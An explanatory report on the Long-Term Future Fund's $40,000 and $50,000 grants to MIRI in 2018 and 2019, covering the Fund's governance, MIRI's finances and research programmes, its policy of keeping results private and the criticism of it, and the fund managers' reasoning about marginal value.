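# The Long-Term Future Fund's grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in November 2018 and April 2019

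## What were the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI and the two grants?

The Long-Term Future Fund is a pool of donations that pays for work meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, much of it research on the dangers of advanced AI. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The Fund gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) $40,000 in November 2018 and another $50,000 in April 2019. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend.

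Neither grant was large for MIRI, which spent about $3.75 million in 2018 and had much bigger backers. MIRI had also just decided to keep most of its new research private. The grants are a useful example of a common problem in philanthropy, which is whether a small funder should give to an organisation it admires when larger funders already support it.

### How the Fund worked

The Fund is one of four on EA Funds, a donation platform that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) launched in February 2017. In an update on the platform, CEA (2018) observed that people tend to set up a recurring donation and rarely revisit it, and that those who do end up repeating each other's research. CEA therefore let a few people with more expertise choose the recipients for everyone. Donors in the United States and Britain could also deduct their gifts from tax.

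The fund managers choose the grants, but in 2018 and 2019 they could only make recommendations. CEA held the money, checked that each recommendation met its legal and charitable requirements, and then either paid the grant or declined to.

### What MIRI was

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and self-taught AI theorist, co-founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By 2018 Nate Soares was executive director, Malo Bourgon ran operations, and Yudkowsky was on the research staff. In its fundraising appeal that winter, MIRI (2018) described itself as a "math/CS research nonprofit". Its work was mainly theoretical, though it had begun hiring programmers for a newer, more secretive line of research.

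MIRI was also trying to grow quickly. It wanted to add ten researchers over 2018 and 2019, and had added three by the end of 2018. It ran eight workshops for computer scientists in 2018, hosted nine research interns and took a larger office.

### From one manager to five

For its first year and a half the Fund had a single manager, Nick Beckstead, whose main job was at Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), then the largest funder of AI safety work. On 23 July 2018 Gaensbauer (2018), in *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability*, pointed out that the Fund had made one grant since its launch, of about $14,000, while more than $1 million built up. Gaensbauer also objected that CEA advertised the Fund as a way to back young projects, though Beckstead had written that he lacked the time to vet them and would mostly support organisations he already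 knew. Gaensbauer argued that people should stop donating until this changed.

Three weeks later the Fund paid out everything Beckstead had to give. All four recipients were established organisations, as EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018) records:

| Recipient | Amount from the Fund |
|---|---|
| MIRI | $488,994 |
| Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning | $174,021 |
| CEA | $162,537 |
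| 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation | $91,450 |

MIRI's share was 53% of the total, and more than five times the two later grants combined. The reasoning behind it was thinner than for later grants. Beckstead set the amounts roughly by number of staff, then shifted them towards MIRI because donors had put more into the Long-Term Future Fund than into the other fund he managed. He suggested that recipients use the money to save their employees' time, for instance on better electronics or childcare, since he thought their work "much less funding constrained than it used to be". So the largest grant the Fund had made to MIRI already rested on the view that MIRI was not short of money. MIRI (2018) announced the grant in its summer update and likewise said its main purpose was organisational efficiency and staff productivity.

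The payout addressed the complaint about idle cash but not the one about new projects. More than a quarter of the money went to CEA and 80,000 Hours, which had long been part of CEA. A commenter on CEA's August update added up the grants from all four funds and found that about 22% of donations had gone to groups affiliated with CEA. The commenter also noted that in Britain one person would rarely get to disburse such sums without a board vote.

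Beckstead was already leaving by then. He had told CEA in April, before Gaensbauer's post, that he wanted to step down. He had taken the role expecting to fund projects he liked that Open Philanthropy couldn't fund, but there were few of these, partly because Open Philanthropy's budget in the area grew faster than he had expected. CEA admitted that it had set EA Funds aside in early 2018 and regretted not telling donors. It had also come to worry that drawing managers only from Open Philanthropy and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, left too little variety among the decision-makers.

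CEA's *Announcing new EA Funds management teams*, published that autumn, introduced a replacement committee, with Matt Fallshaw as chair and Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu as members. Beckstead stayed on as an adviser, and Jonas Vollmer of the Effective Altruism Foundation joined him. CEA hoped that five people would have more time for vetting, know more potential applicants and write fuller explanations. It planned three rounds a year, in November, February and June. When a reader suggested that the community had foreseen the old problems long before, CEA agreed that feedback from donors had inspired much of the change.

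According to the announcement, Fallshaw, the new chair, split his time between MIRI in Berkeley and his home in Melbourne. He therefore had a working tie to an organisation that the committee would fund twice in its first two rounds. Managers with a conflict of interest were supposed to abstain, at least under the voting procedure that Habryka later described for the 2019 round. The managers did not mention Fallshaw's tie in either of their write-ups on MIRI, or say who had voted on the grants.

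### November 2018: a round in a hurry

The new team wanted to make some grants before the end-of-year giving season so that donors could see what it was likely to support. The Long-Term Future Fund set an application deadline of Saturday 24 November, which left applicants very little time, and its call for applications was aimed mainly at individuals and small teams who needed less than about $40,000. EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018) gives the payout date as 30 November. Zhu, Toner and colleagues' *November 2018* (2018), a copy posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, gives it as 29 November.

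The Fund awarded $95,500 in all:

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| MIRI | $40,000 |
| A summer school on AI safety | $21,000 |
| An online forecasting community | $20,000 |
| Ought, a nonprofit testing alignment ideas in real applications | $10,000 |
| An informal AI safety meeting alongside the NeurIPS machine learning conference | about $4,500 |

MIRI received 42% of the money in a round whose public call was for small projects. The managers treated MIRI and Ought separately, as established organisations.

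More than 50 smaller projects applied. The managers estimated that they would have been interested in giving these projects about $250,000, but they paid out only $45,500 to new or small projects and left roughly $24,500 of the available $120,000 unspent. They said they had not had time to evaluate many promising applications well enough to fund them. In November they lacked time more than money, so MIRI's $40,000 probably did not keep a small applicant from being funded in that round. MIRI was also quick to assess because it was well known. The managers wrote three sentences about it, which relied on MIRI's own research update and fundraising post.

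### April 2019: a much larger pool

The second round began as an ordinary one-month call early in 2019. Then a single donation of about $715,000 arrived, which nobody at the Fund had expected. On 16 February Habryka (2019), in *Major Donation*, told applicants that the Fund now had about $1.2 million to give, more than it had given away in its whole history, and extended the deadline by a week. (The managers' later account has them reopening applications for two weeks.)

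The Fund received almost 100 applications. The managers recommended 23 grants worth $923,150 and published them on the forum with explanations, some of them several pages long. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) shows that CEA paid 21 of these, worth $875,150. One of the other two was a $20,000 grant to an individual that did not meet CEA's legal requirements. After the applicant revised it, the managers recommended it again in the next round, but CEA rejected it as outside the Fund's historical scope. The other, for $28,000, would have bought medallists at mathematics olympiads copies of a Harry Potter fan novel about scientific reasoning. A private donor paid for this project before CEA had decided. A private donor also paid for the first project, so both went ahead.

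MIRI got $50,000 as an unrestricted donation, which it could spend however it liked. This was a quarter more than in November, but the pool was nine times the size, so MIRI's share fell from 42% to about 6%. CFAR received $150,000 and Ought $50,000. The other 18 grants went to individuals and smaller projects.

EA Funds calls this the April 2019 round but gives 21 March as the payout date. The money was almost certainly paid later, because in its April forum post the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) still described all 23 grants as recommendations awaiting CEA's checks.

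In the comments under that post, Habryka explained how the committee had chosen. It used two methods in turn.

Under the first, every application went into a spreadsheet, where each manager and adviser could score it from −5 to +5, mostly independently. The committee then held video calls to discuss every application that at least one person liked. Members followed up with applicants and referees, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Nearly all the resulting grants had at least two fairly strong supporters and a combined score above 3.

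Some managers disliked the result, because adding up scores favours a project that everybody finds vaguely good over one that a single person finds outstanding and the rest don't understand. So halfway through the review, each manager instead drew up a list of grants worth 15% of the total budget and another worth 45%. Grants on the 15% list went through more or less on that manager's judgment, unless a colleague vetoed them. The committee then added grants from the 45% lists until the money ran out. With five managers, up to three-quarters of the budget could in principle go to grants that each rested on one manager's judgment.

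The two methods were designed differently but gave nearly the same results. The committee went with the second, which added one grant to the first method's list and dropped another.

Fifteen per cent of $1.2 million is about $180,000, so one enthusiastic manager could have proposed more than three times the $50,000 that MIRI got, subject only to a veto. The 23 recommendations also came to well under the $1.2 million that Habryka had announced. The managers therefore chose the $50,000 figure and were not limited to it by the voting rules or a lack of money.

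### How much the grants meant to MIRI

The table shows MIRI's finances around the time of the two grants. The 2018 results come from MIRI's annual review, published in 2019, and the fundraiser, reserves and forecast figures come from its fundraising appeal. The 2019 figures are plans and promises, the only figures for that year that anyone deciding in spring 2019 could have had.

| Item | Amount |
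|---|---|
| Income, 2018 | just over $5.1 million |
| Spending, 2018 | just over $3.75 million |
| Year-end fundraiser, 2018 | $946,981 from 345 donors |
| Reserves, late November 2018 | about 1.5 years of planned spending |
| Forecast spending, 2019 | $4.4 million to $5.5 million, most likely $4.8 million |
| Open Philanthropy grant, announced 1 April 2019 | $2,112,500 over two years |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative grant, announced the same day | $600,000 |

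In 2018, MIRI took in about $1.35 million more than it spent, a surplus fifteen times the two grants combined. If its reserves covered a year and a half at the forecast rate of spending, they were around $7 million.

Open Philanthropy was MIRI's most important funder. It had given MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about the research, and then $3.75 million over three years from October 2017. The grant that MIRI (2019) announced on 1 April was in addition to these, and Open Philanthropy set its size by averaging the views of a small committee of staff and outside advisers. Spread evenly, the two overlapping grants were worth about $2.3 million a year, close to half of what MIRI expected to spend in 2019. Open Philanthropy now lists the 2019 grant at $2,652,500, apparently because it added money that November. The gap between the two funders widened in the spring of 2020, when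 the Fund gave MIRI $100,000 and Open Philanthropy awarded it $7,703,750 over two years, the largest grant in MIRI's history up to then, according to MIRI's *April 2020 Newsletter* (2020).

The November grant equalled 1.1% of MIRI's spending in 2018, and the April grant 1.0% of its central forecast for 2019 (0.9% to 1.1% across the forecast range). Either grant would have covered a little under four days of MIRI's costs. The Fund had given MIRI more under Beckstead. Its two grants in 2018 totalled about $529,000, a tenth of MIRI's income that year, and the committee's $40,000 was less than 8% of that total.

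## What was MIRI researching, and why did it keep most results private?

For the November 2018 grant, the fund managers relied on a research update that Soares (2018) published on MIRI's blog on 22 November, about a week before the Fund paid. Other staff wrote parts of it. Soares used the update to explain MIRI's research, announce that most results would now stay inside the organisation, and recruit software engineers.

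### Deconfusion

Soares calls the aim of MIRI's research "deconfusion", which means making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 as much as it confused him at ten. He wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides, which would seem to give 8 = 0.

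In the late nineteenth century, Georg Cantor defined two infinite collections as the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. If you add eight items to the front of an endless list, everything else moves down eight places, and you can still number the items 1, 2, 3 and so on. The list is therefore the same size as before, and subtracting infinity from infinity has no definite answer. By twenty, Soares could think clearly about all this, despite being a worse mathematician than Cantor, because he had inherited Cantor's concepts.

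MIRI thought that AI alignment still lacked concepts like these. Soares admits that he would struggle to explain coherently what "optimization" means, or what it means to aim an AI system at a goal. He also thinks developers could reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, without ever working this out. Evolution, which involved no understanding, selected for genes that spread but produced people who like ice cream and use birth control. Developers who train a system hard towards one goal might likewise end up with a system that pursues a different one.

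Deconfusion is hard for a donor to see from outside. Soares concedes that the case for MIRI's progress rested mostly on abstract arguments, with little to show. He quotes Anna Salamon, CFAR's president and a member of MIRI's board, who wrote that without the concept of deconfusion MIRI's efforts "would strike me as mostly inane".

### Agent Foundations

MIRI's older research programme, Agent Foundations, dates from 2014. By 2018 its main subject was "embedded agency", the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, as a real AI system would be. Such a system would be much smaller than the world, would have to reason about itself, and might have parts that work against each other. Standard models of decision-making instead treat an agent like someone playing a video game, who sits outside the game and can't be changed by it.

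Two MIRI researchers, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, divided the subject into four problems. Garrabrant, who led the programme, predicted how much progress MIRI would make on each in 2018 and later scored the published work. MIRI printed both sets of numbers in its annual review, where 1 means limited progress, 2 means weak to modest and 3 means modest.

| Problem | Question | Predicted | Scored |
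|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | How should an agent weigh its options when it is part of the world it acts on? | 3 | 2 |
| Embedded world-models | How can an agent model a world larger than itself? | 3 | 1 |
| Robust delegation | How can an agent hand a task to another agent, such as its successor, and trust it to pursue the same goals? | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment | How can an agent stop its own parts from pursuing other goals? | 2 | 2 |

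Published work fell short of the prediction on three problems and matched it on the fourth. MIRI said it had kept more of its research private than Garrabrant expected, so the scores were a poor guide to its overall progress. That may well be true, but outsiders couldn't tell slow research from unpublished research. MIRI also stopped making these predictions for 2019 because it couldn't foresee what it would disclose, and so donors lost one of their few ways to judge its progress.

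The programme's reputation has held up better than those scores suggest. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving a personal view some years later, called the Agent Foundations team a "slam dunk" and thought many of its ideas had become basic to how AI researchers discuss agency.

Its best-known result is logical induction, from 2016, which concerns how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Ordinary probability theory is little help because it requires you to give a probability of 1 to anything that follows logically from what you already accept. Every theorem follows from the axioms, so a reasoner who obeyed this rule would have to know every theorem from the start. Real reasoners don't have time to work out every consequence. If someone asks you whether the trillionth digit of pi is a 7 and you can't calculate it, 10% is a sensible answer, even though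 the digit is already fixed.

The 2016 paper used the idea of a market to set a standard for such answers. Each mathematical statement is a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the statement's probability. Prices change from day to day as a computer proves more statements. The market is a "logical inductor" if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. If the market kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 30 cents for successive distant digits of pi, a trader could make unlimited profits by selling those shares. In a logical inductor, prices must therefore settle near 10 cents, well before anyone calculates the digits.

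"Logical Induction" proves that an algorithm can meet this standard, though the algorithm is far too slow to use. Soares writes that machine learning researchers had no use for logical induction and weren't supposed to. He was excited because a few years earlier MIRI couldn't write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, even in principle, and now it could.

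### The new directions

In December 2017 MIRI (2017) told donors that it would start testing more of its ideas in software and wanted to hire engineers. The work grew out of separate ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, another MIRI researcher, who had begun a forerunner of it around 2015. In the 2018 update Soares described the work's themes but withheld the technical details.

The most ambitious theme was a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the method developers use to train modern neural networks. A program measures the network's errors, adjusts its internal numbers slightly to reduce those errors, and repeats this many times. The resulting network often works very well, but nobody designed its reasoning, and it is hard to inspect. MIRI wanted an equally general method that produced systems people could understand and direct from the outset. The method didn't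 have to be fast or convenient, and Soares said it would not be sorting cat pictures "anytime soon". MIRI also hoped to find parts of thinking that could be made transparent, and to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into software.

The researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. A Haskell program specifies what kind of data each part takes in and returns, and the computer rejects the program if the parts don't fit together. This suited the researchers, who wanted to reason about their software through abstract theory.

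The new research also changed whom MIRI could hire. Agent Foundations had needed an unusual sort of mathematician who shared MIRI's taste in problems, because there was little else to guide the work. The new research needed software for testing intuitions and tools for running the next test quickly, both of which good engineers could build. Soares also found that it was easier to see what to try next, so new hires could share MIRI's taste less closely. He was looking for people as good as a top Google programmer, but they didn't need a doctorate or research experience. Within a week, MIRI (2018) had updated its fundraising appeal to say that Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer, had joined.

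MIRI said in its review of the year that progress on the new directions was steady but significantly slower than it would have liked, partly because of the usual difficulties of writing software. Outsiders had little means of checking this. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on the research, took public questions in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. He described his job as thinking about various kinds of mathematics and implementing related things, and warned that there were many questions he couldn't answer.

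Some readers doubted that the plan made sense even in outline. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had linked to the update in *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a post on LessWrong, a forum used by many alignment researchers. In the comments, John Maxwell argued that MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimization" to mean both finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function and an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. Soares had partly conceded this by admitting that the word still confused him.

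Charlie Steiner raised a doubt that was harder to answer: any system that can recognise cats will be complicated, whatever it is made of, so people probably couldn't follow how it works. Steiner was unsure what "designed for transparency and alignability" would mean in practice. A worked example might have cleared this up, but MIRI had just decided not to give any.

### The case for keeping results private

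Under MIRI's "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, results stay internal unless someone decides to release them, usually because the release would bring a specific safety benefit. Soares said he was describing how he thought about the decision, not trying to prove that any rational person would agree.

He first argued that explaining research to outsiders takes time that researchers could spend on more research. Speed mattered because MIRI thought that AGI could destroy humanity and that nobody knew how long there was to prepare. MIRI also believed it would do more good by working on the problem itself, because most work motivated by AI safety already aimed to persuade people or build up the field.

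Soares also thought outsiders would lose little, because he considered MIRI's current work to be at best like Michael Faraday's notes on electricity and magnetism. Faraday recorded his discoveries in hundreds of pages of notes, which James Clerk Maxwell later reduced to a few equations. Most scientists could safely skip the notes and wait for the equations. Soares also kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood their purpose, so he doubted that publishing more like them would help.

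Alignment research could also help people build powerful AI sooner, before anyone knew how to control it. Soares compares two pieces of mathematics to explain this risk. The first is interval arithmetic, in which a computer stores a range instead of a single rounded number. It might store the square root of 2 as between 1.41 and 1.42, so that the user knows how large the error could be. This is useful, but it doesn't make any calculation faster. Soares argues that if a theory of alignment turned out like that, MIRI should publish it as widely as possible.

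Probability theory is different because researchers relied on it to invent machine learning, even though you can build a program that recognises images without thinking much about probability. If alignment theory could also lead to new AI methods, publishing it might do harm. Soares saw no way to tell in advance which kind of insight MIRI would find, so he preferred to wait before publishing, possibly for a very long time.

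The arguments for secrecy from speed and from danger are strongest under opposite assumptions about when AGI will arrive. Speed matters most if AGI is near, but then, as Soares points out, MIRI's ideas would have little time to affect how anyone builds it, and publishing them would be fairly safe. The danger is greatest if AGI is far off, when there is also more time for slower, open research. MIRI's staff disagreed about the timing, and Soares didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon, so secrecy makes sense as a hedge.

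His remaining argument is that researchers who expect to publish shy away from ideas that might be dangerous, as nearly any good idea in this field might be. When MIRI tried retreats and rooms where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside, people reported thinking more freely. Under the new policy, researchers could have an idea and discuss it with colleagues, and worry about its safety only before releasing it more widely.

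The evidence for this flinching was the researchers' own impressions, including Soares's. David Manheim offered some outside support on LessWrong, saying that people working on biosecurity face a similar problem because they avoid publicly discussing how to prevent an attack in case they give someone the idea. He agreed that keeping thought and speech separate has a real downside. His account makes the flinching plausible but doesn't show how much research MIRI was losing to it.

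### What MIRI expected to lose

Soares lists five costs of the policy and expected them to be substantial:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and to judge them.
- Researchers elsewhere would progress more slowly without MIRI's ideas.
- MIRI would get less feedback from visitors and from other institutions.
- Donors would find it harder to know whether the work was worth supporting, so MIRI would find it harder to raise money.
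- Keeping secrets would itself take effort and cause social friction.

He hoped to make up some of the loss in recruitment and wasn't very worried about slowing other researchers down. He thought the other three costs would "probably be paid in full", and they were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier. It could adopt the policy now partly because money was less of a constraint. The healthy finances that helped MIRI keep its research private also made its need for the Fund's money doubtful, and the secrecy made its work hard to judge.

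The policy was less strict than its name suggests. Agent Foundations researchers continued to publish some of their work. Evan Hubinger, who joined MIRI in 2019 after an internship at OpenAI, thought it was important to collaborate with other alignment and machine learning researchers, and MIRI agreed that his research could stay public by default. The policy also did not rule out sharing results privately. In 2017 MIRI had said it aimed to pass new insights to leading AI developers, and Soares left open the option of telling selected groups, though these were unlikely to include small donors.

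### How people responded

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that MIRI was the first prominent AI research organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the step was useful, if only because others would learn from the consequences. OpenAI had already written in its charter that it expected to publish less in future for safety and security reasons.

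The LessWrong discussion was mostly sympathetic. Ben Pace called the policy "very bad" for outreach and for building the field, but sensible for an organisation that cared only about research progress. Soares had said outright that this was MIRI's position, so he and Pace hardly disagreed on this point.

Two other commenters in Bensinger's thread raised complaints that this doesn't settle. TurnTrout was planning a dissertation on a closely related topic and said it would be frustrating to spend years rediscovering what MIRI already knew. Soares admits that duplicated work is a drawback and suggests that people in this position contact MIRI or join it, but that helps only those MIRI is willing to tell about its research.

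Donald Hobson worried about students, who learn the subject from MIRI's published work and so have been thinking along the right lines for years by the time they are ready for a job there. He suggested that MIRI put even rough notes online once it was confident they were safe. Soares's argument that half-formed ideas are useless to practising scientists doesn't address this concern, because a keen student may well read the rough notes. MIRI's workshops were a partial substitute, but those for computer scientists admitted only people who already seemed good enough, or nearly good enough, to hire.

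Donors had the most reason to complain about the secrecy. Every December a pseudonymous analyst on the Effective Altruism Forum compared AI safety charities on behalf of donors, mainly by reading what they had published. In 2018 the analyst found that MIRI had published almost nothing that year, and warned that funding anyone who claimed to have important secrets would let charlatans take advantage, while refusing would push honest researchers to reveal dangerous ideas for money. MIRI might have been silent because it had found something dangerous, because it had found nothing worth publishing, or because it enjoyed the feeling of having secrets. The analyst's best suggestion was that large donors read the private work and vouch for it to everyone else, but there was no sign that MIRI had arranged this.

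The analyst held almost the same view a year later, and added in the 2019 comparison that talented, reclusive teams have often spent years on pointless work. One reader replied that openness had never provided much of a check, since few outsiders had examined MIRI's research even when it was public. This is partly true, but the logical induction paper is a counterexample, since it helped persuade Open Philanthropy to make its much larger 2017 grant. A researcher whom MIRI funded replied that donors could judge an organisation by whatever it did publish. That rule is workable, but donors who followed it would give MIRI no credit for the new directions, the work it was expanding to do. Habryka later argued that donors could reasonably trust MIRI without seeing its reasoning.

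Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher from 2015 to 2017 who worked on logical induction, criticized the organization's secrecy in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). She recalled that MIRI had become very secretive before she left, and that managers told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, in case someone had to reveal that they were on a secret project. Researchers were supposed to ask an executive instead, who would put people with similar projects in touch. Taylor left before MIRI announced the 2018 policy, so her account doesn't show how it worked in practice. But if her memory is right, MIRI's early secrecy also divided colleagues from each other, which undercuts Soares's picture of researchers trading ideas freely inside MIRI.

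Soares, however, recalled that researchers themselves had asked for closed projects, and said he offered to help because they kept getting stuck on questions about who could know what. He accepted that Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but felt she had misconstrued some of their conversations. Taylor acknowledged that not everyone remembered a rule against asking, though she remembered objecting to it.

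Taylor's more basic objection, in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), doesn't depend on anyone's memory. She argued that MIRI asked a great deal of its staff and donors because it claimed its work was extraordinarily important, then withheld the information they needed to test that claim. MIRI said the information was dangerous, but any evidence that would have shown this was secret too. Soares had published his general reasons for secrecy, which anyone could weigh, but donors could not examine a particular result to judge whether it was dangerous, or any good. His argument doesn't solve this problem, and he had said himself that donors would find the work harder to judge.

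## Why did the fund managers support MIRI, and why with small sums?

MIRI now kept most of its results private, so the fund managers had little recent research to judge, and neither of their write-ups mentions that they saw any unpublished results. They had to decide based on MIRI's older publications, its own account of its plans and what they knew about its staff.

### The November 2018 explanation

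EA Funds published the managers' three-sentence explanation of the $40,000 grant. MIRI wanted money for the research directions in its recent update, and the managers believed that this work was "one promising approach to AI alignment research". MIRI had also written in its fundraising post that it could use more money productively, with examples of how extra funding had helped that year.

Only the second sentence is the managers' own judgement, and they gave no reasons for it. They didn't mention that MIRI had announced its secrecy policy in the update they cited, or that it already had large reserves. They also didn't explain why they chose $40,000.

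The fund managers did explain the amount for Ought, the other established organisation in the round. They gave it only $10,000 because they understood that it was held back more by hiring than by funding. The grant was partly meant to show what kind of organisation they were likely to support in future. MIRI was behind on its hiring plan, so the same argument might have applied to it.

The managers also made a rough budget for the coming year. They expected to find about $800,000 worth of good small projects and assumed, without arguing for it, that established organisations should get 60% of the money. That implied about $1.2 million a year for organisations like MIRI.

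A commenter on Zhu, Toner and colleagues' *Long Term Future Fund November grant decisions* (2018) doubted that established organisations needed the money. The commenter thought they were mostly limited by hiring and by how fast they could safely grow, while small, unproven projects were short of funds. One of the managers replied that they basically agreed. In April, established organisations got 27% of the money the managers recommended, down from 52% in November.

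### Habryka's case in April 2019

The explanation for the $50,000 grant, which EA Funds published with the rest of the round, is much longer. Habryka wrote it, and since the manager most excited about a grant usually wrote it up, it probably gives the view of the grant's strongest supporter rather than one all the managers agreed on. Habryka wrote that there were arguments for some of his grants that were easier to defend in public, but that he had tried to give the reasoning that actually drove his decisions.

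Habryka saw MIRI as trying to follow Alan Turing, Claude Shannon and John von Neumann in creating a fundamental theory that helps people understand a wide range of powerful phenomena. MIRI's theory would be about intelligent agents. He thought that understanding agents well enough to think clearly about them was "plausibly necessary" for building AGI that goes well in the long term.

He also thought MIRI was making real progress, though he wasn't confident how fast. His example was logical induction, a result that had surprised him. He didn't know whether it would lead to further theory, but he had long been pessimistic that methods like MIRI's could make progress at all, and he took it as some evidence that they could.

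The rest of his case was mostly about the people:

- MIRI's core staff had worked on alignment when funding, status and a stable social life all pulled the other way, which he took as a strong sign of integrity.
- MIRI had also worked on projects that taught its way of reasoning, including LessWrong, CFAR and the Harry Potter novel. Habryka considered these some of the main reasons that a community concerned with existential risk existed.
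- Many people he trusted supported MIRI. Its funders included Open Philanthropy, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) and Jaan Tallinn, and its advisers included the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.
- He judged the staff exceptionally competent. MIRI had hired early employees of several good startups, as well as the Haskell developer Edward Kmett, and he rated its operations team the best he had dealt with.

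Logical induction is the only research result that Habryka discussed, and it came from the older Agent Foundations programme. MIRI was expanding a newer line of work, for which he cited only the quality of the programmers. Logical induction had also helped persuade Open Philanthropy to make its large 2017 grant, so when Habryka cited both the result and the funder, he was partly counting the same evidence twice.

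The side projects are even weaker evidence for a donor in 2019. They show that MIRI's staff could win people over to a cause and a way of thinking. But MIRI had since decided that it would do more good through research than persuasion, so a new donation wouldn't fund more persuasion.

### Does integrity justify funding work that a donor can't assess?

Habryka concluded from the staff's early years that MIRI would often be right to pursue an odd-looking project even when he couldn't understand why it was good. He called this an "outside view", meaning a judgement based on someone's general record rather than the details of the case. This matters for a secretive organisation because it gives donors a reason to fund research they can't see.

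Years of work without much money or status are good evidence of sincerity. They make it less likely that MIRI was using secrecy to hide a fraud, which was one worry about its policy. But a sincere team can also spend years on a dead end. If sincere teams are equally stubborn whether their ideas are good or bad, their stubbornness doesn't help a donor tell which ideas are good.

MIRI's history also offers some evidence of good judgement. Its staff took alignment seriously well before most other people did, which is a reason to trust their choice of problem. It is a weaker reason to trust their choice of method, and it is little evidence of good judgement in the engineers who joined after alignment had become a funded field.

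Habryka was more careful about this elsewhere in the same round. He recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student working on how to limit an AI system's side effects. Habryka admired the way Turner worked but doubted that this line of research would do much for the core problems. He relied on other alignment researchers who were excited about it, and thought he wouldn't have recommended the grant without them. For MIRI he listed admirers but didn't report asking any of them about the new research. Integrity is a fair reason to keep an open mind about a strange project, but a poor substitute for asking other researchers about it.

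A reader called Dunja had raised the general problem when CEA announced the new committee. She couldn't see which members were expert researchers, and asked how they planned to evaluate research grants. Fallshaw answered that the committee would consult outside experts when it didn't know enough. Dunja replied that only researchers in the relevant field can properly assess a research grant, and that nobody would fund vaccine work just because the team seemed trustworthy and enthusiastic. She accepted that academics might be biased against research on the far future, but thought a funder could reduce the bias by asking them narrow questions about method. A reviewer of MIRI's research would also have needed access to its private work.

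### Why only $50,000?

Despite his praise, Habryka recommended a small grant because MIRI's finances were solid. Marginal value, the good done by the next dollar, is what matters to a donor, and he thought MIRI's next dollar would do less than earlier ones had. He added that he would think very differently if he had tens of millions to give away each year, presumably because a funder of that size would soon run out of good small projects.

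Habryka wasn't comfortable with this reasoning, though. Funders in effective altruism commonly ask whether an organisation has room for more funding, and stop giving once an extra dollar does much less than it did earlier in the organisation's life. He thought this habit had helped many small organisations get started, but suspected it also led funders to give too little to the best organisations.

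He argued that impact is probably heavy-tailed, with a few projects doing far more good than the typical one. He guessed that it follows a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of impact follows a bell curve. If, for illustration, each standard deviation on that curve multiplies impact by about 3.2, then one project in six is more than 3 times as good as the typical project, one in 44 is more than 10 times as good, and one in 740 is more than 30 times as good.

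Habryka expected much of a project's marginal value to come from things that stay the same as it grows, such as its core staff, its philosophy and the problem it chose. If so, an outstanding organisation would still be outstanding after its budget doubled, and donors who think they have found one should keep giving.

### A worked example with assumed numbers

Whether Habryka's argument succeeds depends on how quickly returns fall as a budget grows. He gave no figures, so the ones here are invented. Let the marginal value of a dollar be

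k·B^(−η)

where k is the quality of the organisation, B is its budget and η (the Greek letter eta) sets how fast returns fall. Compare an organisation with a budget of $4 million, roughly MIRI's size, with a $50,000 project. The large budget is 80 times the small one, so the large organisation's next dollar does more good only if its quality is more than 80^η times as high. The last column assumes that it is 10 times as high.

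| η | Effect of doubling a budget on the next dollar's value | Quality ratio needed | Where the next dollar does more good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Falls by 50% | 80 | The small project, by 8 to 1 |
| 0.5 | Falls by 29% | About 9 | The large organisation, just |
| 0.25 | Falls by 16% | About 3 | The large organisation, by more than 3 to 1 |

The two are equal when η is about 0.53. So two donors who agreed that MIRI was ten times as good as a small project could still disagree about where to give if they had different guesses about η.

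A $50,000 grant would double the small project's budget, so the last dollars would do less than the first. With η = 1, that lowers the quality ratio needed from 80 for a single dollar to about 56 for the whole grant, and the small project is still the better choice.

The formula also assumes that returns fall smoothly. Even a very good organisation may gain almost nothing from the next dollar if it has money in the bank and can't find people to hire. MIRI's reserves and slow hiring suggest that it was closer to this case than to the bottom row of the table.

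### Habryka's doubts about his own argument

Habryka gave three reasons to hesitate. One was that he had a lot of trouble telling which projects were in the top tail, and a donor benefits from a heavy tail only if they can identify those projects. In the example, if the large organisation is equally likely to be 10 times as good as the small project or only as good, it is 5.5 times as good on average, and it is the better choice only if η is below about 0.39. MIRI's secrecy made this uncertainty harder to reduce.

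He also saw value in spreading money widely to learn more. If funders can't judge a field until organisations have worked in it for a long time, they should back a broad range of them early. Economists and computer scientists call this the trade-off between exploring new options and exploiting the best one known. This argument counts fairly strongly against funding MIRI, since a funder would learn very little by giving another $50,000 to an organisation that is nearly 20 years old and keeps most of its results private.

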